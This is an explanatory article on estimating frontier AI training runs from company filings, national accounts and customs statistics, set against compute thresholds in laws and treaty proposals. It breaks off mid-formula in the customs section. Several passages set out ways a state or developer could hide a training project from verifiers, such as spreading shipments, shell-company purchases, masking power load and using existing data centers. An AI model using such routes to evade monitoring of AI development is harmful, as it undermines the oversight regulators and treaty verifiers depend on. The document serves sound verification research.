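# Monitoring frontier AI development through official economic and trade statistics

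## What a large training effort leaves in public records

Governments and companies keep records of spending, trade, construction and electricity use for reasons unrelated to artificial intelligence (AI). Monitoring AI development through official statistics means using those records to estimate who could be training a powerful AI model, where, and on what scale. The method depends on training being expensive. A frontier model, one at or near the limit of what current systems can do, takes many thousands of specialised chips, a building to house them and as much electricity as a city, and all of this spending appears in someone's accounts.

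A national regulator might consult these records to find companies that must report to it, and a treaty verifier might use them to check whether another state is keeping a promise to limit AI training. Researchers have drafted several such treaties, but no state has signed one.

### Training runs and how to measure them

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, whose values are set during training. A computer runs a passage of text through the model, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the word that follows, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. The whole process is called a training run.

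Engineers count the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Engineers measure hardware speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and use "compute" to mean both the calculation and the hardware that supplies it.

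Developers divide a large training run among thousands of chips because a single chip would take decades to finish it. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip since 2023, has a theoretical peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, but it reaches perhaps 40% of that in training because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At that rate, one H100 would need 79 years to complete 10^24 FLOP. Chips that share a training run have to exchange results constantly, so they usually sit close together in a data center with very fast cabling. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100s, the H100's predecessor, for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

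Data centers mix chips of different makes and ages, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* bases the conversion on 8-bit arithmetic, a coarse number format in which an H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second. The figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is for the more precise 16-bit format, so a developer who trains in 8-bit could finish in roughly half the time.

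### From money to calculation

A developer that buys its own training hardware records the purchase as capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets, and the sum later becomes part of national investment statistics. Many developers rent instead, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which own almost none of the hardware they use. The purchase then appears in the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon or another cloud company, mixed with equipment for its other customers.

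A large training effort spends money on chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, so nearly every country has to import them. Importers declare the product code, value and country of origin to customs, and statistical offices publish the totals. Chip designers also report their sales to investors.

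The training effort next needs a building. The building's owner applies for construction permits and often for environmental permits to run backup generators, and statistical offices survey construction spending. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the growth of AI, combines permits with satellite images to follow individual sites. Its *AI data centers* puts the time from empty land to operation at under two years for the largest of these sites.

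Supplying the data center with electricity leaves records in a grid connection application, the local utility's filings, and an energy agency's monthly or annual figures.

Economic records do not cover the final step, calculation, because no statistical office counts FLOP. The developer records the number in its own logs, and a government learns it only if a law obliges the developer to report it. Every economic record therefore measures an earlier step rather than the FLOP that AI laws and treaty drafts limit.

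### Two reference projects

Two hypothetical projects provide a scale for the later figures. Both use H100s, with assumed values of 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilization. The small project has 1,000 chips, delivers 4 × 10^17 useful FLOP/s, and reaches 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days. The large project has 100,000 chips and reaches 10^27 FLOP in about 290 days.

| | Small project | Large project |
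|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
| Peak speed | 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Power | about 1 MW | about 130 MW |
| Total calculation | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Duration | about 29 days | about 290 days |
| Hardware, if bought | about $45 million | about $4.5 billion |
| Chip time, if rented | about $1.9 million | about $1.9 billion |

The power figures use a formula from Epoch AI's *Estimation*. It multiplies an H100's maximum draw of 700 watts by 1.82 to include the rest of the server and the network, and by 1.14 for cooling and other losses in the building. At peak, the large project needs about 130 MW at the servers and 145 MW for the whole site. The small project needs a hundredth of that, a little over 1 MW.

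Epoch AI estimates a 2025 price of $26,000 per H100 for the chip module alone. Its cost formula adds 64% for the server around the chip, raises that total by 23% for the network between servers, and then subtracts 15% for the discount that large buyers negotiate. A buyer of only 1,000 chips might not get the discount, in which case it would pay about $52 million.

Colossus, a cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI had built by March 2025, provides a check on these sums. It had 200,000 chips, about $7 billion of hardware and 300 MW of power, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). Half of Colossus would be $3.5 billion and 150 MW, so the formula's power estimate is close and its cost estimate is somewhat high. Neither cost figure includes the building. A complete one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances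 of AI*, and at that rate a 130 MW site would cost about $5 billion.

The small project could rent its chips instead of buying them. An index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 per chip-hour in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), while the median advertised price was $3.53. The project needs about 694,000 chip-hours, which would cost $1.9 million at the lower price. It would need no new chips, building or grid connection, because these already exist and appear in the records under the cloud company's name.

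The large project would be too slow for a developer in a hurry. An Epoch AI analyst told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips and probably more. Under the assumptions used here, 200,000 H100s would finish in about 145 days. A developer trying to hide the project might well prefer to use fewer chips and take longer.

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. At that rate, the chips for a training run of fixed size cost half as much after 1.7 years, so a project of 10^24 FLOP becomes less conspicuous in public records over time. But Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost and power needs of the leading AI supercomputers both doubled roughly every year, which makes the largest projects more conspicuous.

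### The thresholds a monitor would enforce

How much a monitor has to detect depends on the law or treaty's compute threshold, the amount of compute above which a rule requires reporting, licensing or a halt. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its provider takes on extra duties. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to exceed that threshold within months, and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

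American legislators have mostly set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 training operations. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that number in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal oversight bill introduced on July 23, 2026, also uses it to define a frontier model. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as referred to committee.

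Compute thresholds in treaty proposals vary much more widely. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which give a numerical limit above which all training would be prohibited. One sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, another at 10^25, and the other two at 10^27. Three of the four would start monitoring or licensing well below that limit. The strictest would monitor runs from 10^22 FLOP and any cluster larger than about 16 H100s, or roughly $400,000 worth of chips.

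Current frontier runs lie near the top of this range. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run trained xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, the largest run would have passed 10^27 FLOP around the end of 2025 and reached several times that a year later. Developers seldom publish their training compute, so there has probably been a larger run that is not publicly known.

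| Total calculation | Where the number appears | Time on 1,000 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Strictest prohibition in a treaty proposal | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act; prohibition in one treaty proposal | 290 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | California, New York, FRONTIER Act | 8 years | 29 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Grok 4 | 40 years | 145 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | Prohibition in two treaty proposals | 79 years | 290 days |

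How useful economic records are depends heavily on the compute limit being enforced. A monitor enforcing a limit of 10^27 FLOP has to notice an investment of billions of dollars, while one enforcing a limit of 10^24 has to notice somebody renting 1,000 chips for a month. Existing data centers make monitoring harder still, because they can host a large training run without anything new appearing in trade or construction records. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle data center, which serves Anthropic, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. On the assumptions above, it could pass the EU's threshold in about ten hours and complete the large project's whole run in about six weeks.

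Two of the proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison also limit computing speed. One would ban clusters above 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s), and the other would ban clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s). Economic records suit this kind of limit far better than a limit on total FLOP, because a monitor who has counted the chips in one place has measured what the rule restricts.

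### Regulators and treaty verifiers

A domestic regulator can order a company to disclose its training runs, demand its electricity bills and fine it for false answers. Statistics help the regulator mainly to find companies that have not disclosed their runs, and a rough signal is good enough because an inspector can follow it up the next week.

The government that a treaty verifier is checking may itself be hiding AI development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that well-resourced states run or support the main AI projects and try to defeat the checks. Scher and Thiergart suggest reading the paper as an answer to how the United States and China would verify each other's compliance. Such a state can delay, falsify or stop publishing its own statistics, but it has much less control over its trading partners' records,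 especially those of the countries that sell it chips.

This is one reason to put more weight on chips than on the later links. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips and their supply chain instead of relying on finding secret data centers. They argue that covert sites may be hard to detect and that advances in distributed training will let many smaller sites act as one, whereas the chip supply chain is narrow enough to watch. They have inspectors and secure hardware in mind, which is far more demanding than reading trade figures. But the argument partly applies to statistics, since a narrow supply chain also means that few countries' export records matter.

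### The proposal to use economic records

The idea of applying such records to AI treaties comes from *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes ten ways to detect unauthorized training runs or data centers. Five are national technical means, an arms-control term for methods a state can use without the suspected state's approval. Two of the five rely on satellites and whistleblowers, and the other three use economic data. For each of these three methods, the paper gives a precedent and a way to defeat the method.

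A verifier monitoring energy would look for patterns of power use that suggest a large cluster. The data would come from devices that measure grid activity or from grid records obtained through espionage. The verifier would then convert the energy reaching a site into an approximate number of FLOP. Wasil and colleagues concede that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations and that the conversion needs more research. An evader could mask the load or put the data center inside a power plant.

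Customs analysis would search import and export records for a surge of AI chips into a region, far beyond what its declared facilities need. According to the paper, such a surge "would indicate non-compliance". That claim is too strong, because a distributor restocking for resale would produce the same surge. The comparison also works only if there is already a reliable list of declared facilities. A state could also avoid an import surge by making its own chips or using older ones.

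In a financial intelligence approach, banks would flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, and analysts would compare the flagged purchases with customs data. The obvious way for buyers to evade this is to purchase through shell companies.

The precedents offer limited support for monitoring AI development through public statistics. For customs data, Wasil and colleagues cite Blue Lantern, a program in which the U.S. State Department checks individual arms sales before and after shipment rather than working from trade totals. For finance, they cite the suspicious activity reports that American banks file with the Treasury's financial crimes unit. Those reports are confidential, and no foreign verifier could count on seeing their equivalent in Beijing or Moscow. The energy precedent comes closest to the use of open statistics. Economists have compared China's reported growth with its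 energy consumption and suspected that the growth was exaggerated. But they were testing a figure for an entire economy, while a verifier has to find one facility inside it.

### Four tests for any record

Whether the proposal can work with published figures depends on each record's resolution, reporting lag and coverage, and on whether the record shows AI training itself or only the capacity for it.

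The resolution of a set of records is the size of the smallest project that can be distinguished from other activity in the same figures. Suppose that a country's monthly server imports normally swing by $500 million in either direction. The large project's $4.5 billion of hardware would stand out if it arrived in a single month. Spread over twelve equal shipments, it would add $375 million to each month and could be mistaken for strong demand. The small project's $45 million would be too small to notice at any pace. A buyer who can wait can therefore make a large project harder to detect by spreading out its shipments, even if every shipment is recorded.

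The reporting lag is the time between an event and the publication of the statistics that record it. The small project ends after 29 days, before most monthly statistics covering its first day are published. The large project can be detected earlier because the chips and the building come before the run, so construction figures published six months late may still appear before the run starts. Electricity figures with the same delay would first show the run when it was more than half finished. If the relevant rule were the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, the large project would have crossed it on the third day of the run.

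A record's coverage is the share of the relevant activity that it includes, and even a prompt, detailed record can have low coverage. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its database of data centers held 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States. Pilz and colleagues, working from public reports a year and a half earlier, captured 10% to 20%. Half the total may be enough for studying trends, but it is a poor basis for concluding that a project does not exist, because a state that wanted to conceal one would choose a place where coverage is low.

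Identification is the hardest of the four, because chips and electricity serve many purposes besides training. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Training is a minority use even inside a leading developer. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest site at the time could complete more than twenty runs of that size every month. The site's chips and electricity bill would look much the same if it completed one very large run or none.

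A developer's training runs can get smaller even as its computing capacity grows, so spending on compute can be a misleading guide to the size of a run. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Yet the final training run of GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, released in February.

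## Company accounts and national investment figures

A few listed American companies buy much of the world's AI hardware, and securities law requires them to publish what they spend. They file Form 10-Q with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) after each of the first three quarters of their financial year, and an audited annual report after the fourth. The 10-Q includes a cash flow statement, which lists purchases of property and equipment, and notes on leases, purchase commitments and revenue by region.

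The figures come out quickly compared with the time it takes to build a data center. Microsoft published its *FY27 Q1* release, for the quarter that ended on September 30, 2026, on October 28. Google's parent company, Alphabet, dated its 10-Q the same day, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). A server that Alphabet paid for on September 30 therefore entered the public figures after 28 days, and one that it paid for on July 1 after 119 days. However, the small reference project could finish four training runs in 119 days.

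On May 5, 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed letting American companies file a half-yearly report, Form 10-S, instead of the quarterly 10-Q. The new form would be due 40 or 45 days after the period ends, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies*. The rule was still a proposal in late November, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), which criticized the proposal for understating the harms. If the SEC adopts it, a purchase made on January 1 by a company that switches might not appear in its filings until August 9, 220 days later.

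### The largest buyers

In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) calculated from four companies' results that they spent $210 billion on capex between July and September 2026. The last column below compares the large reference project's $4.5 billion of hardware with each company's capex forecast for the year, using the midpoint where the company gave a range.

| Company | Capex, July–September 2026 | Change from a year earlier | Forecast for 2026 | Large project as a share of forecast |
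|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | about $220 billion | 2.0% |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | +114% | $195–205 billion | 2.3% |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +30% | about $170 billion | 2.6% |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | $135–145 billion | 3.2% |
| All four | $210 billion | +84% | $720–740 billion | 0.6% |

These forecasts are too imprecise to reveal a project of 100,000 H100s. Alphabet's range is $10 billion wide, and Amazon gives only an approximate number. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October because other companies delivered capacity late. That cut is larger than the cost of the project's hardware.

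Companies report past spending much more precisely, to the nearest million dollars, but a monitor would also need to know how much the company would have spent without the hidden project. Professional analysts can't predict this accurately enough. *微软，业绩全面超预期*, by the Chinese financial news service 财联社 (2026), reports that they expected Microsoft's capex for the quarter to be $50.7 billion, which missed the actual figure by $5.5 billion. Simple extrapolation does no better. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) gives Alphabet's capex as $35.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $44.9 billion in the second. Assuming the same percentage growth again would have overestimated the third quarter by $5.2 billion.

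Company accounts are more useful for finding newcomers. A listed company that normally spends $500 million a year could not add $4.5 billion without its shareholders noticing.

### From dollars to chips

To estimate how much compute a company bought, an analyst has to separate spending on AI hardware from the rest of capex, then divide it by the price per unit of compute. D'Innocenzio (2026) notes in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Amazon's spending plan includes robots, semiconductors and satellites. Of the $78.7 billion in third-quarter spending, $51.1 billion went to Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business.

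Companies disclose information about servers mostly in remarks to investors. Alphabet said that the "vast majority" of its third-quarter capex went on technical infrastructure, and that about 65% of the infrastructure spending was for servers and networking equipment. The calculation below starts from these remarks and Alphabet's $51.4 billion total. Alphabet did not quantify "vast majority" or say how much of the equipment was for AI, so the rows for those two shares are assumptions.

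| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical infrastructure as a share of capex | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Servers and networking as a share of infrastructure | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| AI equipment as a share of servers and networking | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| Spending on AI equipment | $18 billion | $24 billion | $30 billion |
| Cost per H100-equivalent, with server and network | $45,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
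| H100-equivalents bought | 400,000 | 790,000 | 1.5 million |

The $45,000 price is the large project's hardware cost per chip. The two lower prices allow for one and two years of improvement at Epoch AI's 49% annual rate. Google also designs many of its own AI chips, called TPUs, and probably pays less for them than it would pay Nvidia for equally fast chips.

The high estimate is almost four times the low one. The difference, 1.1 million H100-equivalents, would equip eleven large projects, and it all comes from one company's spending in one quarter. Price contributes more to this uncertainty than any other step, and analysts can reduce the uncertainty by matching chip makers' sales to particular buyers.

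D'Innocenzio reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, which allows a rough check on the method. At that rate, Amazon would install about 570,000 chips in a 92-day quarter. If AWS divided its spending as Alphabet did, with the middle assumption for AI, it spent about $25 billion on AI equipment, or $44,000 per chip. That price is plausible, so the method probably gets the number of chips roughly right. It does not give the amount of compute, because Amazon installs chips of its own design as well as Nvidia's, and Jassy did not give the mix.

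Changes in what a company buys can matter more than changes in its total spending. Microsoft's capex rose 30% in a year, but 财联社 reports that the share spent on short-lived assets, mainly processors, rose from half to about three-quarters. Spending on those assets therefore almost doubled, from about $17 billion to $34 billion. Not all of the increase bought more computing power. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* notes that the figure includes higher memory and storage costs, and it also covers ordinary processors (CPUs), which do little of the computation in AI training.

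Companies can also change the categories they use. In July, Alphabet expected to spend about 60% on servers and 40% on data centers and networking, according to S&P Global (2026). By October it was grouping networking with servers. If the mix had stayed the same, networking would account for 5% of spending. Epoch AI's cost formula implies about 12%, so either the mix changed or Alphabet divided the categories differently.

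Even total capex depends on the definition. Fitzgerald's $78.7 billion for Amazon includes finance leases, while 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, gives $75.9 billion for the same quarter. The $2.8 billion difference would pay for a cluster of about 60,000 H100s. Microsoft's $45.2 billion differs from the $39.4 billion of cash it paid for property and equipment because the larger figure includes finance leases and because Microsoft often receives equipment in one quarter and pays for it in another. An analyst who switched between the two measures could infer a large project that doesn't exist or miss one that does.

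### Leases and spending by other companies

Microsoft's capex includes finance leases, which resemble buying an asset on credit, but excludes operating leases, which resemble ordinary rent. In July 2026 the company announced that it would assume its data centers last 25 years instead of 15, which changed its reported capex.

Under American accounting rules, a lease can qualify as a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's remaining life, and companies commonly set the cutoff at 75%. If a company raises its estimate of a building's remaining life from 15 years to 25, a 15-year lease covers only 60% of that life, so the same contract can become an operating lease and no longer count as capex. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that the shift to operating leases lowered expected capex for 2026 to about $175 billion, and that Microsoft's investment plans were otherwise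 unchanged.

Other arrangements put the spending in a different company's accounts from the start. Meta owns 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will begin leasing the Texas site in 2028 and the Louisiana site in 2029. Other investors are responsible for the remaining $33 billion, almost a quarter of Meta's forecast capex for 2026. Fitzgerald, who follows these accounts closely, was unsure whether even Meta's 20% would appear in its capex.

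Rijo reports that Alphabet's 10-Q also lists $98.5 billion of guarantees and similar promises for other companies' data centers and power equipment. Under some of them, Google would have to pay a tenant's bills if the tenant failed to. The total does not show who will use the computers.

Google also sells complete TPU systems to customers. It counts them as inventory rather than capex until it delivers them. Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion nine months later. Rijo notes that the company did not explain the increase, but unsold TPU systems could account for much of it. After a sale, the hardware belongs in the customer's accounts, which a private customer might never publish.

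S&P Global reports that even Alphabet was supplementing its own data centers with cloud capacity rented from other companies, which it pays for as a running cost. If the owner of that hardware publishes accounts, adding up every company's capex would still count it once, but under the owner's name rather than Alphabet's.

Purchase commitments are the earliest sign of investment in company accounts, since a company reports them before the hardware arrives. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924.4 billion in purchase commitments, more than four times its expected capex for 2026, and another $130.5 billion in data center and energy leases that had not yet started. But the commitments cover electricity and video rights as well as chips and servers, and some run past 2031, so they show that Alphabet expects to keep growing but not what it will build in any given year.

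### Private developers and billing addresses

A developer whose shares do not trade publicly, such as OpenAI, does not have to file quarterly accounts, but its suppliers do, and their accounts contain some information about it. At the end of June 2026, Microsoft's business customers had signed contracts for $678 billion of services that Microsoft had not yet delivered. That total had grown 84% in a year, or 25% excluding OpenAI.

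Those percentages give a minimum for OpenAI's share. The total a year earlier was about $368 billion. If none of that came from OpenAI, the other customers' contracts grew 25% to about $461 billion, which leaves $217 billion for OpenAI. If OpenAI already had contracts a year earlier, its share is larger. A regulator could learn from Microsoft's accounts that OpenAI had agreed to buy at least $217 billion of services, but not how much of this was for training or when OpenAI would use it.

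Chip makers' accounts include sales to private buyers, but revenue by region can reflect where customers are billed instead of where the chips go. In its annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia attributed about $23.7 billion, or 18% of its revenue, to Singapore. It explained that customers used Singapore to centralize their invoices, and that shipments there made up less than 2% of revenue. Hardware worth at least $21 billion therefore went elsewhere.

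An analyst who read the regional table as showing where chips were shipped would have wrongly placed a huge stock of AI chips in Singapore. Some Singapore-billed chips may have reached China in breach of American export controls, but the gap between billing and shipping is not evidence of this, because a multinational that pays all its invoices through one office would produce the same gap.

### Training, research and serving users

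No accounting rule requires a company to separate the cost of training from the cost of serving users. Microsoft mentions "R&D compute capacity" as one reason for its rising operating expenses, but does not give the amount. It also told investors that nearly 90% of its $214 billion in annual cloud revenue came from customers other than frontier model companies. Frontier model companies therefore paid Microsoft somewhat more than $21 billion for all purposes combined.

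The best evidence on how developers divide compute comes from Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI rather than published accounts. Research took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. If most of that went to experiments, as in 2024, final training runs used less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute and cost less than $4.5 billion of the projected $9 billion in research spending.

Within that limit, OpenAI could have rented the chips for two runs the size of the large project, or for none, without changing its total spending. One developer's spending pattern in 2024 is also a weak guide to other companies, especially those with fewer users to serve.

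The division of chips between training and serving users can change faster than the hardware itself. Meta said in October that its AI model Muse was very compute-intensive to run, and that it expected to make the model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If Meta succeeds and demand for Muse grows only threefold, most of the chips now serving users will become free for other work. Meta could then start a much larger training run without buying any hardware, so the change would not appear in its capex.

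### Chinese companies

Chinese companies publish less than American ones, and the amount varies with where they list their shares. Alibaba lists in New York and Hong Kong and publishes quarterly results that include capex. It is a foreign private issuer, so it does not have to file a 10-Q. The SEC's proposal would therefore not apply to it, according to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*. Tencent lists only in Hong Kong, where the stock exchange requires reports every six months, but it chooses to publish quarterly figures, including capex. Either company could publish less without breaking an American rule.

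China's two most important private buyers, Huawei and TikTok's owner ByteDance, are among the hardest to follow. Kuehn and Chawla's *Behind the Billions* puts ByteDance's planned capex for 2026 at $23 billion, but describes the figure as reported, so it carries less weight than one from filed accounts. Huawei, which both makes and uses AI chips, is owned by its employees. It publishes an annual report but not the quarterly accounts that an American company has to file.

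Chinese companies also spend less, which makes a large project easier to see in any accounts they publish. Kuehn and Chawla put Alibaba's AI and cloud plan at $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year on average, which is less than Alphabet spent in any of the past five quarters. Hardware worth $4.5 billion would be a quarter of Alibaba's annual average, compared with 2% of Amazon's forecast. But estimating compute from spending would be harder, because Chinese companies are turning to domestic chips that may cost more or less than Nvidia's for the same speed.

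Spending by a state program might not appear in company accounts at all. Kuehn and Chawla report that Beijing is preparing to spend $295 billion on data centers over five years, or $59 billion a year on average. If a government agency bought the equipment, no listed company would have to report the purchase as its own capex. A listed Chinese supplier might report the sale, but could combine it with sales to ordinary customers.

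### National accounts

National accounts are meant to cover the whole economy, including private companies. In the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes a first estimate of each quarter's GDP about a month after the quarter ends. The accounts include investment in computers and related equipment, a category that contains office laptops as well as AI servers. The BEA normally revises the estimate in each of the next two months, as more complete data arrive, and again in an annual update that revises several years of earlier figures.

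Epoch AI estimates that American investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share. With GDP at roughly $31 trillion a year, that is about $110 billion in the quarter. Private developers' share can't be found by subtracting the listed companies' capex from this total. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four largest companies alone spent about $133 billion in that quarter, which would leave a negative remainder. Their capex includes warehouses and foreign data centers, while national accounts cover all kinds of investment but only within the country.

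The large project's hardware would be about 4% of Epoch AI's estimate for the quarter even if it all arrived in those three months. A 4% revision to the estimate would hide the project, or create the appearance of one that did not exist. Adjusting for inflation adds another source of error, because the BEA's price index for computers is meant to account for quality improvements across all kinds of machines. The unadjusted dollar figure is a better starting point for estimating AI hardware.

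Individual projects are easier to see in the national accounts of small economies. In a country with a GDP of $100 billion, the large project's hardware would equal 4.5% of a year's output and would be very hard to miss in the investment figures. GDP itself might barely change, because statisticians add imported servers to investment and then subtract them as imports. A monitor would therefore do better to look at the import figures, which customs offices usually publish monthly.

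## Customs and trade statistics

When a server from Taiwan arrives at an American airport, the importer or its broker files a declaration with U.S. Customs and Border Protection. The declaration identifies the product with a code from the Harmonized System (HS), an international list of traded goods. The first four digits are the heading, such as 8471 for computers, and the next two divide it into narrower groups. Almost every country uses the same six digits and then adds its own. American codes have ten digits, and Taiwan's have eleven, according to *Goods Import and Export Regulations Data (For Statistical Reference)* (2013).

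No six-digit code covers AI hardware alone. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Nvidia classifies its complete AI servers under 8471.50 and its graphics cards and AI accelerators under 8473.30, the code for computer parts. An ordinary web server can also fall under 8471.50, and a laptop casing under 8473.30.

Choosing the right product code can be difficult. *ATLAS* (2025), which presents a language model trained for the task, reports that several postal operators suspended parcels to the United States in 2025 because they could not assign the right codes. Companies that ship expensive servers have more help than people posting parcels, but they also make mistakes. According to the notes to the U.S. Census Bureau and U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, July 2026* (2026), most errors in declarations involve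 missing or invalid product codes and missing or wrong quantities and weights. These errors barely affect total imports, but they can distort the figures for individual products, which are the ones needed to monitor AI development.

### Who publishes the figures, and when

Statistical offices publish their monthly totals at very different speeds.

| Publisher | Finest public detail | Usual delay after the month ends |
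|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 10-digit codes | 1 day for totals, about two weeks for detail |
| Taiwan | 11-digit codes | 8 or 9 days for totals |
| China | 8-digit codes | one to two weeks for totals, about three weeks for detail |
| United States | 10-digit codes | about four weeks for totals, five for detail |
| UN Comtrade | 6-digit codes | from a few months to more than a year |

Taiwan's Ministry of Finance announced on September 9 that August 2026 exports were $82.4 billion, according to Business Today's *Taiwan’s Surging Exports Spillover To Malaysia’s E&E Sector* (2026). This speed helps monitors because many AI servers, or the chips inside them, come from Taiwan. South Korea, which makes much of the memory in AI servers, also publishes provisional trade totals for the first 10 and 20 days of each month.

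The U.S. Census Bureau published total goods imports for October 2026 on November 27. The total was a record $365.3 billion, according to Osmonbekov's *Trump, the trade deficit and AI* (2026). The report that separates computers from other machinery was due on December 8, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Trade Deficit Narrows in September as Imports Set Records* (2026). The delay can be much longer. After a government shutdown, *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, September 2025* (2025) came out on December 11, 72 days after the month ended.

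UN Comtrade, the United Nations' trade database, collects national figures in one place, but only after each country reports them. It has no separate entry for Taiwan, which is not a UN member, and puts Taiwan's trade under "Other Asia". A monitor would therefore have to get figures for Taiwan, the most important exporter, from Taiwanese sources.

### Three codes for AI hardware

In *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, US Federal Reserve economists de Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate AI hardware in these statistics using three six-digit product codes. They rejected the World Trade Organization's list of about 100 AI-related product lines, which runs from raw silicon to high-end servers and includes many goods with little connection to AI.

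| HS code | Official category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units | Nvidia DGX, a complete AI server |
| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | Nvidia HGX baseboard, which holds the AI chips inside a server |
| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers | Graphics cards |

World trade under the three codes came to $272 billion in the first half of 2025, 65% more than a year earlier. The codes' share of all goods trade rose from about 1% in 2018 to 2% in 2025. According to the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data*, monthly American imports rose from $13.2 billion in January 2025 to $24.3 billion in July. Monthly imports into China and Hong Kong peaked at $18.7 billion in March, probably because buyers were stocking up before new restrictions, and fell to $9.4 billion by July.

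These totals include a lot of ordinary equipment. World imports under the same codes averaged $23 billion a month in 2022, before the AI boom, and $45 billion a month in the first half of 2025. If trade in ordinary servers and parts stayed at its 2022 level, AI hardware made up about half of the 2025 total.

World totals also count some hardware twice. The Dallas Fed notes that Wiwynn, a Taiwanese company, expanded its production in Juárez, Mexico, of servers for American data centers in 2024 and 2025. A board that travels from Taiwan to Juárez, and then to Texas inside a finished server, enters the import statistics of both Mexico and the United States.

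The United States has a ten-digit code for graphics processors (GPUs), 8542310040, but it is a poor guide to AI hardware. De Soyres and colleagues found that American imports under this code were far below what TSMC's production of Nvidia chips would imply. They attribute the gap to manufacturers usually mounting GPUs on cards or in servers before export, so that the chips are recorded under the larger product's code. Searching only for the GPU code would therefore miss most of the GPUs.

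The Federal Reserve published the note on February 13, 2026, but its world data series ended 197 days earlier, at the end of July 2025. If the large reference project had started its run then, when its last servers arrived, it would have been two-thirds finished by publication.

### Comparing the records of buyer and seller

Every legal shipment between two countries should appear twice, as an export in one country's statistics and as an import in the other's. Economists call the paired figures mirror statistics. For one product and one month, the difference between them is

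D = X × (1 + f) − M

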